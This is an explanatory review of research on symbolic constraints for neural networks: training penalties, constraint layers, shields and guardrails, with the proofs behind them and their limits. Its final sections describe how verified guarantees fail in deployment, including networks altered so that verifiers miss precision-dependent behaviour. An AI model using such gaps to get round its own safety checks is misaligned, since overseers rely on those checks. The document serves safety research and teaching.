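# Do symbolic constraints make neural networks safer, more controllable and more interpretable? The evidence

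## What symbolic constraints are and what is claimed for them

A symbolic constraint is a rule in a formal language, such as logic or program code, that designers want a neural network's outputs or actions to satisfy. A neurosymbolic model combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules of this kind. Researchers have built such models since the late 1980s, and many now argue that the rules make learned systems safer, easier to control and easier to understand.

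### A car, two concepts and a rule

In a car with a dashboard camera, a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, can take in each image and return one probability for "pedestrian" and another for "red light". "Pedestrian" and "red light" are concepts, which are named intermediate values that the network predicts and a rule uses. People write the rule by hand, and here it says that the car must stop if either is present. The step from pixels to concepts is too complicated to write by hand, so the network learns it through training. Training adjusts the weights little by little to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of example images.

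*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example of this case. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian". If the two are independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability of "stop" is therefore 0.92, and the car stops.

The specification is the full set of rules and definitions against which someone checks the system. Here it includes the stop rule and the definition of "pedestrian", including whether a person pushing a bicycle counts. Small choices in the specification matter. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), which uses an earlier version of the example, a pedestrian or a red light implies stopping, so a car that never moves satisfies the rule. In the later version, the car stops if and only if a pedestrian or a red light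 is present. That excludes the car that never moves, but it also lets the car drive on when a fallen tree blocks the road.

### Where a rule can act

One way to impose the rule is to add a penalty to the training loss, a term that grows when the network breaks the rule. In this design the network predicts the action as well as the concepts, so it can contradict itself by giving high values to "pedestrian" and "go" at once. Each contradiction raises the loss, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The developer chooses how heavily the penalty counts relative to ordinary errors. The rule is not applied after training, which keeps the finished model fast but leaves it able to contradict itself on new images. Marconato and colleagues point out that this may happen even when the penalty on the training images is zero. Penalties often appeal for reasons other than compliance. Giunchiglia,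 Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022) note in their survey of the field, *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, that penalties let a network learn from fewer labels, because a rule excludes some answers even for an unlabelled image.

The rules can also be built into a constraint layer, a final step that changes the network's output so that it always satisfies them. The car's network then no longer predicts the action, because the layer computes it from the concepts, as in the 0.92 calculation above. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs using an alarm that should sound for a burglary or an earthquake. With a penalty, the developer trains three predictors (burglary, earthquake and alarm) and penalizes disagreement among them. A layer needs only the burglary and earthquake predictors and computes the alarm from them, so the alarm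 cannot disagree with them. However, a layer adds computation. If it is exact and probabilistic, it may have to weigh every combination of concepts, and each added yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations.

Finally, the rule can act on behaviour, outside the network. An agent is any system that chooses actions in sequence, and a shield blocks or replaces an agent's action when, according to a formal model, the action could break a safety rule. If the car's driving software is about to accelerate towards a red light, the shield makes the car brake instead. It can also do this during training, when trial and error might otherwise hurt someone. Agents built on language models act by calling software tools. For them, the counterpart of a shield is a symbolic guardrail, a check in ordinary program code that accepts or rejects a proposed action, for example by rejecting any payment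 above a fixed sum.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish encouraging compliance with constraints from enforcing it. Penalties and rewards only encourage compliance, so a network may still violate constraints in a few cases if that improves its accuracy. Layers, shields and guardrails enforce compliance because they act on the network's output before it becomes the final result.

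Even when a constraint is enforced, the car can act unsafely if the network misreads the scene. Suppose the light is green, a person is crossing, and the network assigns probabilities of 0.2 to "pedestrian" and 0.1 to "red light". "Stop" then gets a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, so the car drives on. The layer works as designed, since the action agrees with the predicted concepts, but the network has failed to recognize the pedestrian. Shields have the same weakness because their guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

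### Three claims

Advocates often run the benefits together under words like "trustworthy". They are easier to test apart:

1. Safety: a system with the constraint causes fewer of the specified harms than the same system without it.
2. Controllability: a system with the constraint does what an operator asks more reliably, and changes as intended when the operator corrects it.
3. Interpretability: people who can see the system's concepts and rules predict or explain its behaviour more correctly than people who cannot.

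Good evidence for safety would be a count of harms, such as collisions or leaked records, in matched runs with and without the constraint, preferably in conditions that its designers did not choose. A count of broken rules is weaker evidence, and for a constraint layer it is nearly worthless because the count is zero by construction. The evaluation also has to measure useful work, because otherwise a car that never moves would score best.

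The natural test of controllability is to change an instruction or a rule and see whether the intended behaviour changes while other behaviour stays the same. A shield may improve safety but add little controllability. For example, it can stop a self-driving car from making a bad turn without making the car any better at going where its owner wants.

Testing interpretability requires human participants. An experimenter can show them the concepts and the rule, ask what the car will do at the next junction, and score their answers. A readable rule is little evidence of interpretability on its own. Anyone who drives can understand "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", yet a network can obey that rule and stop at all the right moments while its "red light" value also responds to pedestrians. A passenger who reads "stopped: red light" on the display then learns something false. This is a reasoning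 shortcut, a solution that obeys the rules and gives correct answers but attaches the wrong meanings to the concepts. Marra and colleagues make the related point that explanations from neurosymbolic models are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not by themselves explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

### Who makes the claims, and on what grounds

In 1989 Jude Shavlik and Geoffrey Towell built KBANN, which turned if-then rules into the wiring of a network. Known facts became input neurons, intermediate conclusions became hidden neurons, and final conclusions became outputs. According to the survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues, researchers then wanted to combine hand-written and learned classifiers because their flaws were almost complementary. Li Min Fu's KBCNN followed in 1993 and could also turn the trained network back into rules that a person could read. The claim that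 symbolic constraints make networks more interpretable is therefore about as old as the field, while safety became prominent later.

In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) gave the current claims their slogan, the "third wave" of AI. They start from the familiar complaints that deep learning is brittle, opaque and hungry for data. They propose a cycle in which developers translate knowledge into a network, train it, extract what it has learned as logical statements, reason about those statements, and feed the results back as constraints on further training. They expect this to improve interpretability by providing a trace, a proof history showing why the system reached a given outcome. They grant that a large knowledge base may be no easier to understand as a whole than a large network, and say the advantage lies in explaining single cases. They also insist on measuring fidelity,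 meaning how accurately the extracted rules match the network, since a clear explanation with low fidelity may be wrong. Their case rests on argument and on theoretical results linking logics to networks, not on accident counts or tests with users.

In a later essay, *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) again proposes the cycle as a cure for unreliable AI, but calls extraction the main bottleneck. The essay describes extraction from large language models as "a daunting task, if not impossible", and suggests extracting knowledge from small parts of a network while they train instead.

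*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* applies the cycle to alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human goals and values. The paper explicitly offers this as a rival to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and calls that method "unethical and ineffective". It proposes that users query a trained network in logic and then retrain it on whatever rules they want it to follow.

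The main demonstration uses GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The experimenters first trained simple detectors on the network's internal activity, using 150 images for each concept, to find where it represents stripes or membership of the horse family. They then measured how far the network treats striped, horse-like animals as zebras, which was 0.98 on a scale of truth from 0 to 1 across 3,000 images. As a result, the network classed the quagga, an extinct relative with a brown striped coat, as a zebra. To change this, the experimenters added a rule that striped, horse-like animals are not zebras unless they are black and white. The network satisfied that rule to degree 0.09 before retraining and 0.94 after only five iterations. The quagga's zebra score ended at 0.08, while the network still recognised its stripes and its family.

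This is suggestive but thin evidence for controllability. A person found a behaviour and wrote a formal rule against it, and the behaviour changed. But the figures cover only that rule and a single picture, so they don't show what else changed in the network. The rule was also applied through the training loss, so 0.94 measures how well the network complies but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The most concrete support for the safety claim comes from work on requirements. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation in software engineering that unintended behaviour breaks some requirement, which people may know before they collect any data. Its driving example opens with a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle did not brake or swerve and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

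Their numbers come from ROAD-R, which Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) introduced as the first public driving dataset with requirements written in logic. It has 22 videos of about eight minutes each, 41 labels for objects and their actions and locations, and 243 requirements on which labels may occur together. Six leading video models of the time, trained in the ordinary way, broke at least one requirement in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever confidence threshold the researchers set for reporting a label. One model labelled a traffic light red, then labelled it both red and green in the next frame.

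A medical example in the same manifesto shows that a more accurate model can violate a logical constraint more often. A patient's predicted risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. Yet neural networks trained on UK Biobank records produced at least one such reversal for over 99% of patients. Logistic regression and random forests did so for about 20%, even though the random forests were the least accurate models in the comparison at the five-year mark.

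These results are good evidence that networks trained for accuracy alone break rules that any person would take for granted, but weaker evidence that these violations cause harm. One ROAD-R requirement, for example, is that a traffic light cannot move, and a prediction that breaks it need not endanger anyone. Giunchiglia and colleagues expect little real-world damage from the diabetes errors, and they do not show that a logical requirement would have prevented the Uber crash.

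Controllability is the least well supported of the three claims. Oneto, Navarin and colleagues (2026), in the tutorial *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, call writing constraints in symbolic form and enforcing them during learning "a direct route to more controllable systems". But both methods they cite are training penalties, which encourage compliance without enforcing it. They also list choosing the right constraints and resolving conflicts between them as open problems, and call for benchmarks that measure performance, consistency and quality of explanation together. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) extends the claims to teams of people and machines, where rules could determine when a system hands control to a person and could block hazardous actions. Marra and colleagues more cautiously regard neurosymbolic models as typically interpretable by design, but only when the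 symbolic reasoning stays within bounds and the network's symbols mean what people take them to mean.

### What kinds of evidence there are

- Proofs can show that a rule holds for every input, provided that their assumptions hold and that the specification captures what its authors wanted.
- Experiments on prediction, driving and simulated agents can show how often constraints prevent violations or crashes, and what they cost in accuracy or reward.
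- Experiments on AI agents that use software tools can show whether coded checks stop harmful actions and still let the agent finish its work.
- Experiments on steering text and correcting models can show whether a system follows an operator's instruction or correction, and what else changes when it does.
- Tests of what the symbols mean can show whether "pedestrian" inside the network tracks pedestrians in the street.
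- Experiments with people can show whether reading the rules helps anyone to predict what the system will do.
- Reports from systems in use can show whether constraints hold up in daily operation, though they seldom include a matched system without them.

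## What has been proved about constrained predictors and agents

Proofs are the only evidence about symbolic constraints that covers inputs nobody has tried. They show that if certain assumptions hold, every output of a predictor, or every run of an agent, satisfies the rule to a stated degree. Constraint layers need few assumptions, and engineers can check them on paper because the layer performs a fixed calculation on the network's output. Shields need a correct model of how the environment responds to the agent's actions, which is harder to check. Training penalties have no comparable theorem. Their nearest equivalent for agents is a constraint written into the learning objective. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), this guarantees compliance only in expectation (on average over many runs), which makes it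 unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses.

### How a constraint layer corrects one answer

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a constraint layer for outputs that pick one option from a fixed list, such as a digit or a colour. The network gives each option a score, the scores add up to 1, and the option with the highest score is the answer. If that answer breaks a rule, the layer adjusts the scores so that an allowed option scores highest, while keeping the sum of the squared changes small.

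The calculation has four steps:

1. Among the allowed options, pick the one with the highest original score. Call it t.
2. Form a group A of all other options whose scores are above t's, equal to it, or below it by no more than a tiny margin ε.
3. Pool the scores of t and the group, and share them out evenly except that t ends up ε ahead of the rest.
4. Leave every other score alone.

The new score of t is (ŷₜ + Σ ŷⱼ + |A|ε) / (1 + |A|), where ŷ stands for the original scores, the sum is over the options in the group A, and |A| is the number of those options.

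Konathala and colleagues give an example with three colours. The network gives yellow a score of 0.3 and the other two 0.5 and 0.2, but a rule requires yellow. With ε set to 0.01, the group contains only the colour at 0.5, since 0.2 is already well below yellow's score. Yellow's new score is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.405. The colour at 0.5 drops to 0.395 and the third stays at 0.2, so the scores still add up to 1 and yellow now has the highest.

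Finding the nearest point exactly requires sorting the scores, which is slow on graphics processors, so CASPER approximates it using a group that may be a little too large. This can change some scores more than necessary, but Konathala and colleagues prove that it never changes which option scores highest.

Let S be the non-empty set of allowed options, and let a be the top-scoring option after the layer has acted. By the satisfaction theorem, a ∈ S for every input and every network, provided that ε is small enough (formally, as ε → 0⁺). This holds because the score of t never falls, every member of the group finishes ε below it, and all the other options started more than ε below it.

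The theorem holds for every network, including an untrained one that guesses at random, so it is no evidence about accuracy. It also applies only to the top choice. In the example, the two forbidden colours together still hold 0.595 of the total score, so a program that drew its answer at random in proportion to the scores would break the rule more than half the time.

### Several variables in sequence

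Most useful rules link several variables. CASPER sets these one at a time, in an order the developer chooses. For each variable, it finds the options that the earlier decisions still allow, and applies the four steps only if the network's top-ranked option is not among them.

Early decisions made this way might leave a later variable with no options. To prevent this, the developer runs a compilation step once, before the layer is used. This step goes through the variables from last to first and adds the extra rules needed to keep at least one option open for each.

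Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian and must keep moving if an ambulance is behind it, and the layer sets "pedestrian" first, "ambulance" second and the action last. If both were present, neither stopping nor moving would be allowed, so compilation adds a rule that a pedestrian and an ambulance never appear together. Once the layer has set "pedestrian" to true, it has to output "no ambulance", whatever the camera shows. If there is an ambulance, that output is false even though it satisfies every rule.

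The order in which the layer fixes the values matters even when the rules do not conflict. Under the earlier rule, the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network's highest-scoring predictions are "pedestrian", "no red light" and "go". If the concepts come first, the layer keeps "pedestrian" and changes "go" to "stop". If the action comes first, it keeps "go" and changes "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian". Both outputs satisfy the rule, but the second lets the car drive on when there is a pedestrian in the road.

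The general theorem covers both cases. For any finite, satisfiable set of rules Π, CASPER(m(x)) satisfies Π for every input x, network m and ordering of the variables, again as ε → 0⁺. Because the theorem holds for every ordering, a developer cannot use it to choose a safe one.

### Why exact guarantees are expensive

An exact probabilistic method has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of values that satisfy the rule, a task called weighted model counting. Each yes-or-no label doubles the number of combinations, so the 41 labels of the ROAD-R driving dataset have about 2.2 trillion possible combinations. Good algorithms avoid listing most of them, but the general problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. No known algorithm does that in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula.

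Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, keep the exact calculation but organize it so that it is often affordable. Their layer multiplies the network's probability for each combination by 1 if the combination obeys the rule and by 0 if it does not, then rescales what is left:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the input, y is a combination of labels, q is the network's own probability, c is the 1-or-0 check, and Z is the total probability the network gives to combinations that pass the check.

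One rule is that anything labelled "cat" must also be labelled "animal". Suppose a network assigns independent probabilities of 0.6 to "cat" and 0.5 to "animal". The forbidden combination, a cat that is not an animal, then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The layer sets this to zero and divides the probabilities of the other combinations by 0.7 so that they sum to 1. The probability of "cat" falls to about 0.43, and that of "animal" rises to about 0.71. This guarantee is stronger than CASPER's because forbidden combinations have zero probability, so even a random draw from the output obeys the rule.

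Ahmed and colleagues turn the network's probabilities and the rule into circuits, graphs of additions and multiplications that reuse intermediate results, so the layer doesn't have to go through the combinations one by one. It can then compute Z in time proportional to the size of the combined circuit, but for complicated rules that circuit can be so large that computing Z is still slow.

CCN+, which Giunchiglia and others published in 2024, does not use probabilities for whole combinations. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) explains that the layer first puts the variables in a chosen order and rewrites each rule in if-then form, with the conclusion later in that order than the conditions. It then goes through the scores in the same order and adjusts each one to fit the rules. With "cat" at 0.6 and "animal" at 0.5, for example, it would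 raise "animal" to 0.6, so that any threshold low enough to report a cat also reports an animal. But CCN+ handles only yes-or-no variables, so a single digit becomes ten of them, and the number of rules grows accordingly.

CASPER's layer is quick once compiled, but compilation time grows in proportion to (r + n) · kʷ⁺¹. Here r is the number of rules, n the number of variables, k the largest number of options that any variable has, and w roughly the number of earlier decisions that can jointly restrict a later one. For variables with ten options, kʷ⁺¹ is 100 when w is 1 and a billion when w is 8. Konathala and colleagues also show that no version of the compilation step can run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

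CASPER does not handle numerical rules, such as a limit on a robot's speed, which need different geometry. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) handles numerical rules that are linear in the network's outputs, with limits that may change from one input to the next. In the paper's example, the first output must be at least as large as the second. When the network produces 3 and 5, HardNet's layer changes them to 4 and 4, the nearest point that obeys the rule.

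Min and Azizan also prove that a large enough network with their layer can approximate, as closely as desired, any continuous function that obeys the rules. This addresses a common worry that a hard constraint might leave a network unable to learn what it needs to. The proof requires that every input has at least one output that satisfies all the rules, and that the rules are independent of one another, so there cannot be more rules than outputs. It does not show that training will find such a network.

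### Valid outputs that are wrong

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on three kinds of puzzle. The first uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network reads a set of digits and also predicts their total, and the rule is that the digits it reads must add up to the total it predicts. The second uses maps from the computer game Warcraft II, on which each tile has a weight, from 0.8 for grass to 9.2 for water. From a picture of the map, the network predicts the route between opposite corners with the lowest total weight, and the rule is that the route must be connected and reach the goal. The third is Sudoku with handwritten digits.

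On the first two, the gap between obeying the rule and being right is easy to see:

| Task | CASPER outputs that obey the rule | CASPER outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 16 digits | 100% | 84.5% |
| Sum of 64 digits | 100% | 52.9% |
| Sum of 256 digits | 100% | 11.8% |
| Sum of 1,024 digits | 100% | 2.4% |
| Cheapest route, 12×12 map | 100% | 78.7% |
| Cheapest route, 30×30 map | 100% | 12.1% |

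The sums go wrong because the network misreads about one digit in a hundred, with or without the layer, and a single misreading is usually enough to spoil the total. The layer supplies the arithmetic. For sums of 16 digits, the total was right about 4% of the time without it and about 85% of the time with it. That is a large gain, but ordinary addition could supply it. Several of the rival methods simply read each digit and add them up, so their answers are also consistent by construction. At 1,024 digits, the two approximate methods that finished got 2.0% and 2.3% right, so CASPER's 2.4% is no real advantage. However, CASPER is the only exact method that got that far. Semantic Probabilistic Layers and CCN+ both exceeded the time limit of five seconds per training example on every sum of more than two digits.

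The benefit of the guarantee is clearer on the maps. On the 30×30 grid, an ordinary network produced a valid route only 6.4% of the time, and the approximate methods managed at most 6.1%. The competing exact methods all timed out. CASPER's routes were always valid, though only 12.1% had the lowest possible cost and 40.5% came within 10% of it.

The layer has to stay in place for this to work. When the researchers trained a network with CASPER and then removed the layer, 60.5% of its routes on the smaller map were valid, slightly fewer than the 62.5% for a network that had never had one. Adding the layer to a trained network, with no retraining, gave nearly the full benefit, which is useful for engineers who want to add a rule to an existing model. These results suggest that the network had not learned the rule and that the compliance came from the layer alone.

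The paper's comparison leaves out methods that estimate the cost of each tile and then run a standard shortest-path algorithm on the map. The paper reasonably describes this as a different version of the task, but it also calls it a strong alternative, and someone who only wanted good routes would probably use it.

For both the maps and the Sudoku boards, CASPER also had to use a looser rule that could be compiled. On the maps, it enforces a connected walk that may cross itself, and a separate step then cuts out the loops. On a Sudoku board, every cell interacts with many others, so compiling the rules for the whole board is not feasible. CASPER instead enforces "no repeated digit" separately in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. The theorem therefore covers each row, column or box by itself but not the whole board, where fixing a row may create a repeat in a column.

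Even so, the looser rule helped a great deal. With CASPER, a neural solver completed 66% of the boards correctly, compared with 25% for the best approximate method. After another neural network blanked out doubtful cells and a conventional logic program refilled them, the scores were closer, at 84.7% and 81.0%.

### How to compute a shield

Agents are harder to constrain than predictors because an action that breaks no rule now can make a violation unavoidable later. To identify such actions, a shield needs a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, and transition probabilities, which are the chances of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state.

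A simple example is a car approaching an obstacle on an icy road. The states are "far", "near", "stopped" and "crashed", and the actions are "brake" and "cruise". From "far", braking always leads to "stopped" and cruising always leads to "near". From "near", braking leads to "stopped" with probability 0.9 and to "crashed" with probability 0.1, while cruising always leads to "crashed".

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach that this work follows. It gives an algorithm for building shields from rules in temporal logic, which has operators for time such as "always" and "eventually". The rule for the icy road is "always not crashed".

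The construction first turns the rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads events and enters a "violated" state as soon as the rule is broken. For the icy road, it needs only the states "fine so far" and "violated". A rule such as "after a red light, do not enter the junction before the light turns green" also needs a "waiting" state, because whether the car may enter depends on what happened earlier. The method then pairs every state of the environment with every state of the automaton, so being at the junction while waiting is a different state from being there when the car may enter.

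Next comes the lowest achievable risk V for each pair. It is 1 for a violation. Everywhere else, it is the risk of the best available action, and the risk of an action is the average of V over the states that might follow:

V(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

On the icy road, V is 1 for "crashed" and 0 for "stopped". It is 0.1 for "near", because braking fails one time in ten, and 0 for "far", because the car can brake at once. A classical shield, which allows no risk, therefore blocks "cruise" when the car is far, although cruising for one more step does no immediate harm.

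At run time the shield compares each proposed action with the list of allowed ones and replaces it if necessary, or it gives the agent the list in advance. It never looks inside the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the shield depends only on the rule, the model of the environment and the behaviour that it monitors, so the same proof covers a small network and a very large one. They also name the main drawback, which is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. (In their experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones.)

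### Allowing a little risk

When no risk is allowed, a shield makes every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that was already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) restate this classical theorem in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* and credit it to Alshiekh and colleagues. However, zero risk is often unattainable. If every action carries some tiny chance of disaster, a classical shield may block nearly all of them.

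Heck and colleagues prove that when a rule permits some risk, a shield cannot always stop unsafe agents without interfering with safe ones. For any risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield can do both. Their example amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent left or right. Each side has a safe action and a disastrous one, and the rule allows disaster with a probability of at most 0.5. An agent that takes the disastrous action on only one side has a total risk of exactly 0.5, so it obeys the rule. An agent that takes it on both sides has a total risk of 1, so it breaks the rule. When the coin sends the agent left, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the disastrous action on either side, it interferes with a safe agent that takes the action only on that side. If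 it allows the action on both sides, it lets the unsafe agent through.

Many practical shields judge each step separately and block an action only if its risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor. Heck and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee safety overall, since risks that are acceptable one at a time can add up to more than the limit. They propose shields that are always safe and become more permissive as they gather records of the agent's past choices. These shields can safely be updated between runs, but updating them after every step can let an unsafe agent through, even if each version of the shield is safe by itself.

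*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach. It gives the agent a violation budget, which is the remaining probability with which it may break the rule. With each action, the agent must also commit to a budget for each possible next state, and the shield checks that the average of these does not exceed the remaining budget. In the coin example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. The shield would then allow the disastrous action on the left and block it on the right. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the shield now has information that Heck and colleagues' shields lack.

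### When the model comes from data

The results so far assume that the transition probabilities are known. In practice nobody knows exactly how often a car skids on ice. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent trained with its shield is safe if the safety-relevant part of the dynamics is known. The paper describes this as a strong assumption, but one that most shielding methods make.

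The main result of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues relaxes it. Each transition probability may lie anywhere within a set, such as an interval, and the shield plans for the worst case, as if an adversary picked the value at every step. They prove two things about it:

- The shield is sound. Every agent that complies with it satisfies the rule with at least the required probability, whatever values the adversary picks.
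- The shield is optimal, or very nearly so. For every agent that is safe in this worst-case sense, some compliant agent earns almost the same reward, so the shield rules out little that is worth having.

Soundness requires a finite list of safety-relevant states and an initial worst-case risk within the limit. Optimality has further requirements. In particular, if the shield uses a simplified description of the environment, each history in that description must correspond to only one history in the full environment.

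To get the intervals, the researchers try each action many times in each state, count the outcomes, and compute a range that contains the true probability with a chosen level of confidence. Suppose the only unknown is what happens when the car brakes on ice, the rule allows a crash risk of 0.15, and the car skidded into the obstacle in 10 of 100 trials. The best single estimate is 0.1, so a shield that relied on it would let the car cruise until it was near the obstacle. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. The robust shield uses the upper end, 0.18, which is over the limit, so it makes the car brake early. With 100 skids in 1,000 trials, the interval narrows to about 0.08 to 0.12, and the robust shield lets the car cruise too. More data therefore makes the shield less cautious but no less safe. In the researchers' simulations, shields built on single estimates often missed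 the required level of safety when data were scarce.

The guarantee therefore holds only "with high confidence", and it now involves two probabilities. One is the risk that the rule allows in each run, here 0.15. The other is the chance that the data were misleading and the true value lies outside the interval, here up to 5%. If the true value does lie outside, the proof no longer applies, and the shield's calculation would not reveal the problem. With many unknown probabilities, the chances of error add up, so each interval has to be wider to keep the same overall confidence.

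Events that never occurred in the data pose a further difficulty. If no child ran into the road in 1,000 trials, the true probability could still be as high as about 0.4%, and no number of trials can prove that it is zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designers know which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Either assumption is easy to defend for a board game but much harder to defend for a public road. This is an example of the general problem that a guarantee covers only what someone has encoded.

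Other recent methods rely on different assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* learns the environment with a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and it hands control to a prepared backup policy when the agent gets too close to the edge of the safe region. *ProSh* (2025) uses no model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned critic, a component that estimates how risky each action is, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments. Replacing the model with a critic makes the method easier to apply, but shields were meant to remove the need to trust learned components like this one.

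### A perfect shield behind an imperfect detector

All of these proofs concern the states that the shield receives as input. In a real car, those states come from a detector that makes mistakes, which the proofs do not cover.

Suppose that an obstacle is present in 1 step out of 50, that the detector misses 5% of obstacles, and that the policy always drives on when the shield allows it. The shield makes no mistakes given the symbols it receives, so it stops the car whenever the detector reports an obstacle. In 100,000 steps there are 2,000 obstacles. The detector reports 1,900 of them, and the car stops. It misses the other 100, so the shield lets the car drive on and the car hits them. The collision rate is 1/50 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one collision per 1,000 steps.

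The shield is still well worth having, because without it the car would have hit all 2,000 obstacles. But the log of symbols would contain no violations, because the car never drove on when "obstacle" was true. Only a better detector or a more cautious policy, not better logic, can lower the remaining collision rate. If the detector missed 1% of obstacles instead of 5%, there would be one collision per 5,000 steps.

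The designers can make the proof account for the detector's errors by including them in the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) does something similar. It encodes the safety rule and the noisy sensors in one probabilistic logic program, which gives each action a probability of being safe instead of a yes or no. In the example of the car, if the misses are independent, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a calculation of this kind would rule out always driving on under any sensible limit on risk.

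The guarantee then depends on the error rates that the designers enter. If they measured the 5% miss rate in daylight and the detector misses 20% of obstacles at night, the car will collide once every 250 steps after dark, while the shield still calculates one collision every 1,000 steps.

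## Why a guarantee covers only what has been encoded

A perfect shield behind an imperfect detector is one example of a general objection, which is that a proof covers only what its authors encoded. The proof shows that a formal model of a system satisfies a specification. To get from there to "this system will not cause that harm", one needs four further premises:

1. The rules forbid the harm in question.
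2. The symbols in the rules mean what their authors intended.
3. The model of the environment is right.
4. The running code computes what the mathematics describes.

The proof does not establish any of these. If any of them is false, the harm can happen even if the proof has no errors.

### Correct proofs and bad outcomes

A formal proof can hold even when the rules allow theft. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) had a language model draft a formal contract for an online-banking service, and proved that transfers never change the total amount of money in the bank. The first draft let a user transfer money out of an account they did not own. This did not affect the proof, because theft moves money without creating or destroying any. Farchi found the omission by reading the draft.

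In a reasoning shortcut, a network's symbols have the wrong meaning. For example, it may represent pedestrians as red lights. Marra and colleagues warn that it is dangerous to reuse such a network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people. The vehicle can drive at a pedestrian because the network has predicted a red light, even though every rule holds for the predicted symbols.

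In the earlier case, the shield's model of the environment was wrong. It used the detector's daytime miss rate after dark, and so underestimated the risk of a collision.

Mistakes can also occur when software converts real-world quantities into a network's inputs. Suppose engineers prove that a network brakes whenever its distance input is below 0.2, and the software divides metres by 100, so the car brakes within 20 metres of an obstacle. If a later update divides by 50 instead, the car brakes only within 10 metres, even though the proof about the network still holds. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the gap between a network's numbers and the problem they represent the "embedding gap". *Vehicle* (2024) presents a specification language meant to close it. The engineer writes the rule in metres and states the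 conversion, and a compiler translates them into the property to prove about the network.

### Exact mathematics and rounded arithmetic

Most tools that verify neural networks assume exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits (about seven decimal digits in the common 32-bit format). *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer does the subtraction first.

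A network adds up thousands of products, so its output depends slightly on the order of the additions. Cordeiro and colleagues list several reasons why this order is hard to know. Processors add in parallel, libraries switch between algorithms to save time, and some software merges layers of the network while it runs. The standard file format for passing networks to verifiers does not record the order.

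Rounding could even make a constraint layer fail. The CASPER layer puts an allowed option ahead of the others by a small margin ε, and its theorem holds as ε approaches zero. Near 0.4, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000003 apart, so a margin of 0.000000001 would be lost to rounding. In the earlier example with three colours, yellow and a forbidden colour would tie at 0.4, and a program that breaks ties by list order might output the forbidden one. A larger margin would fix this, but a programmer would not learn of the problem from the theorem.

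The published failures mostly concern robustness, which means that a network gives the same answer for every input within a set radius of a given one. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested a verifier that is supposed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched nearby images and found some that the running network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out.

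Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be correct about the exact network and still wrong about the deployed one, even if it handles its own rounding carefully. They then altered a network that reads handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the computer running it. One version got 98.11% of test digits right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They ran eight published verifiers, in ten configurations, on this and similar networks. All of them missed the behaviour that depended on precision. They also missed the hardest of three variants that depended on the order of additions, though none of the computing environments in the study triggered that variant.

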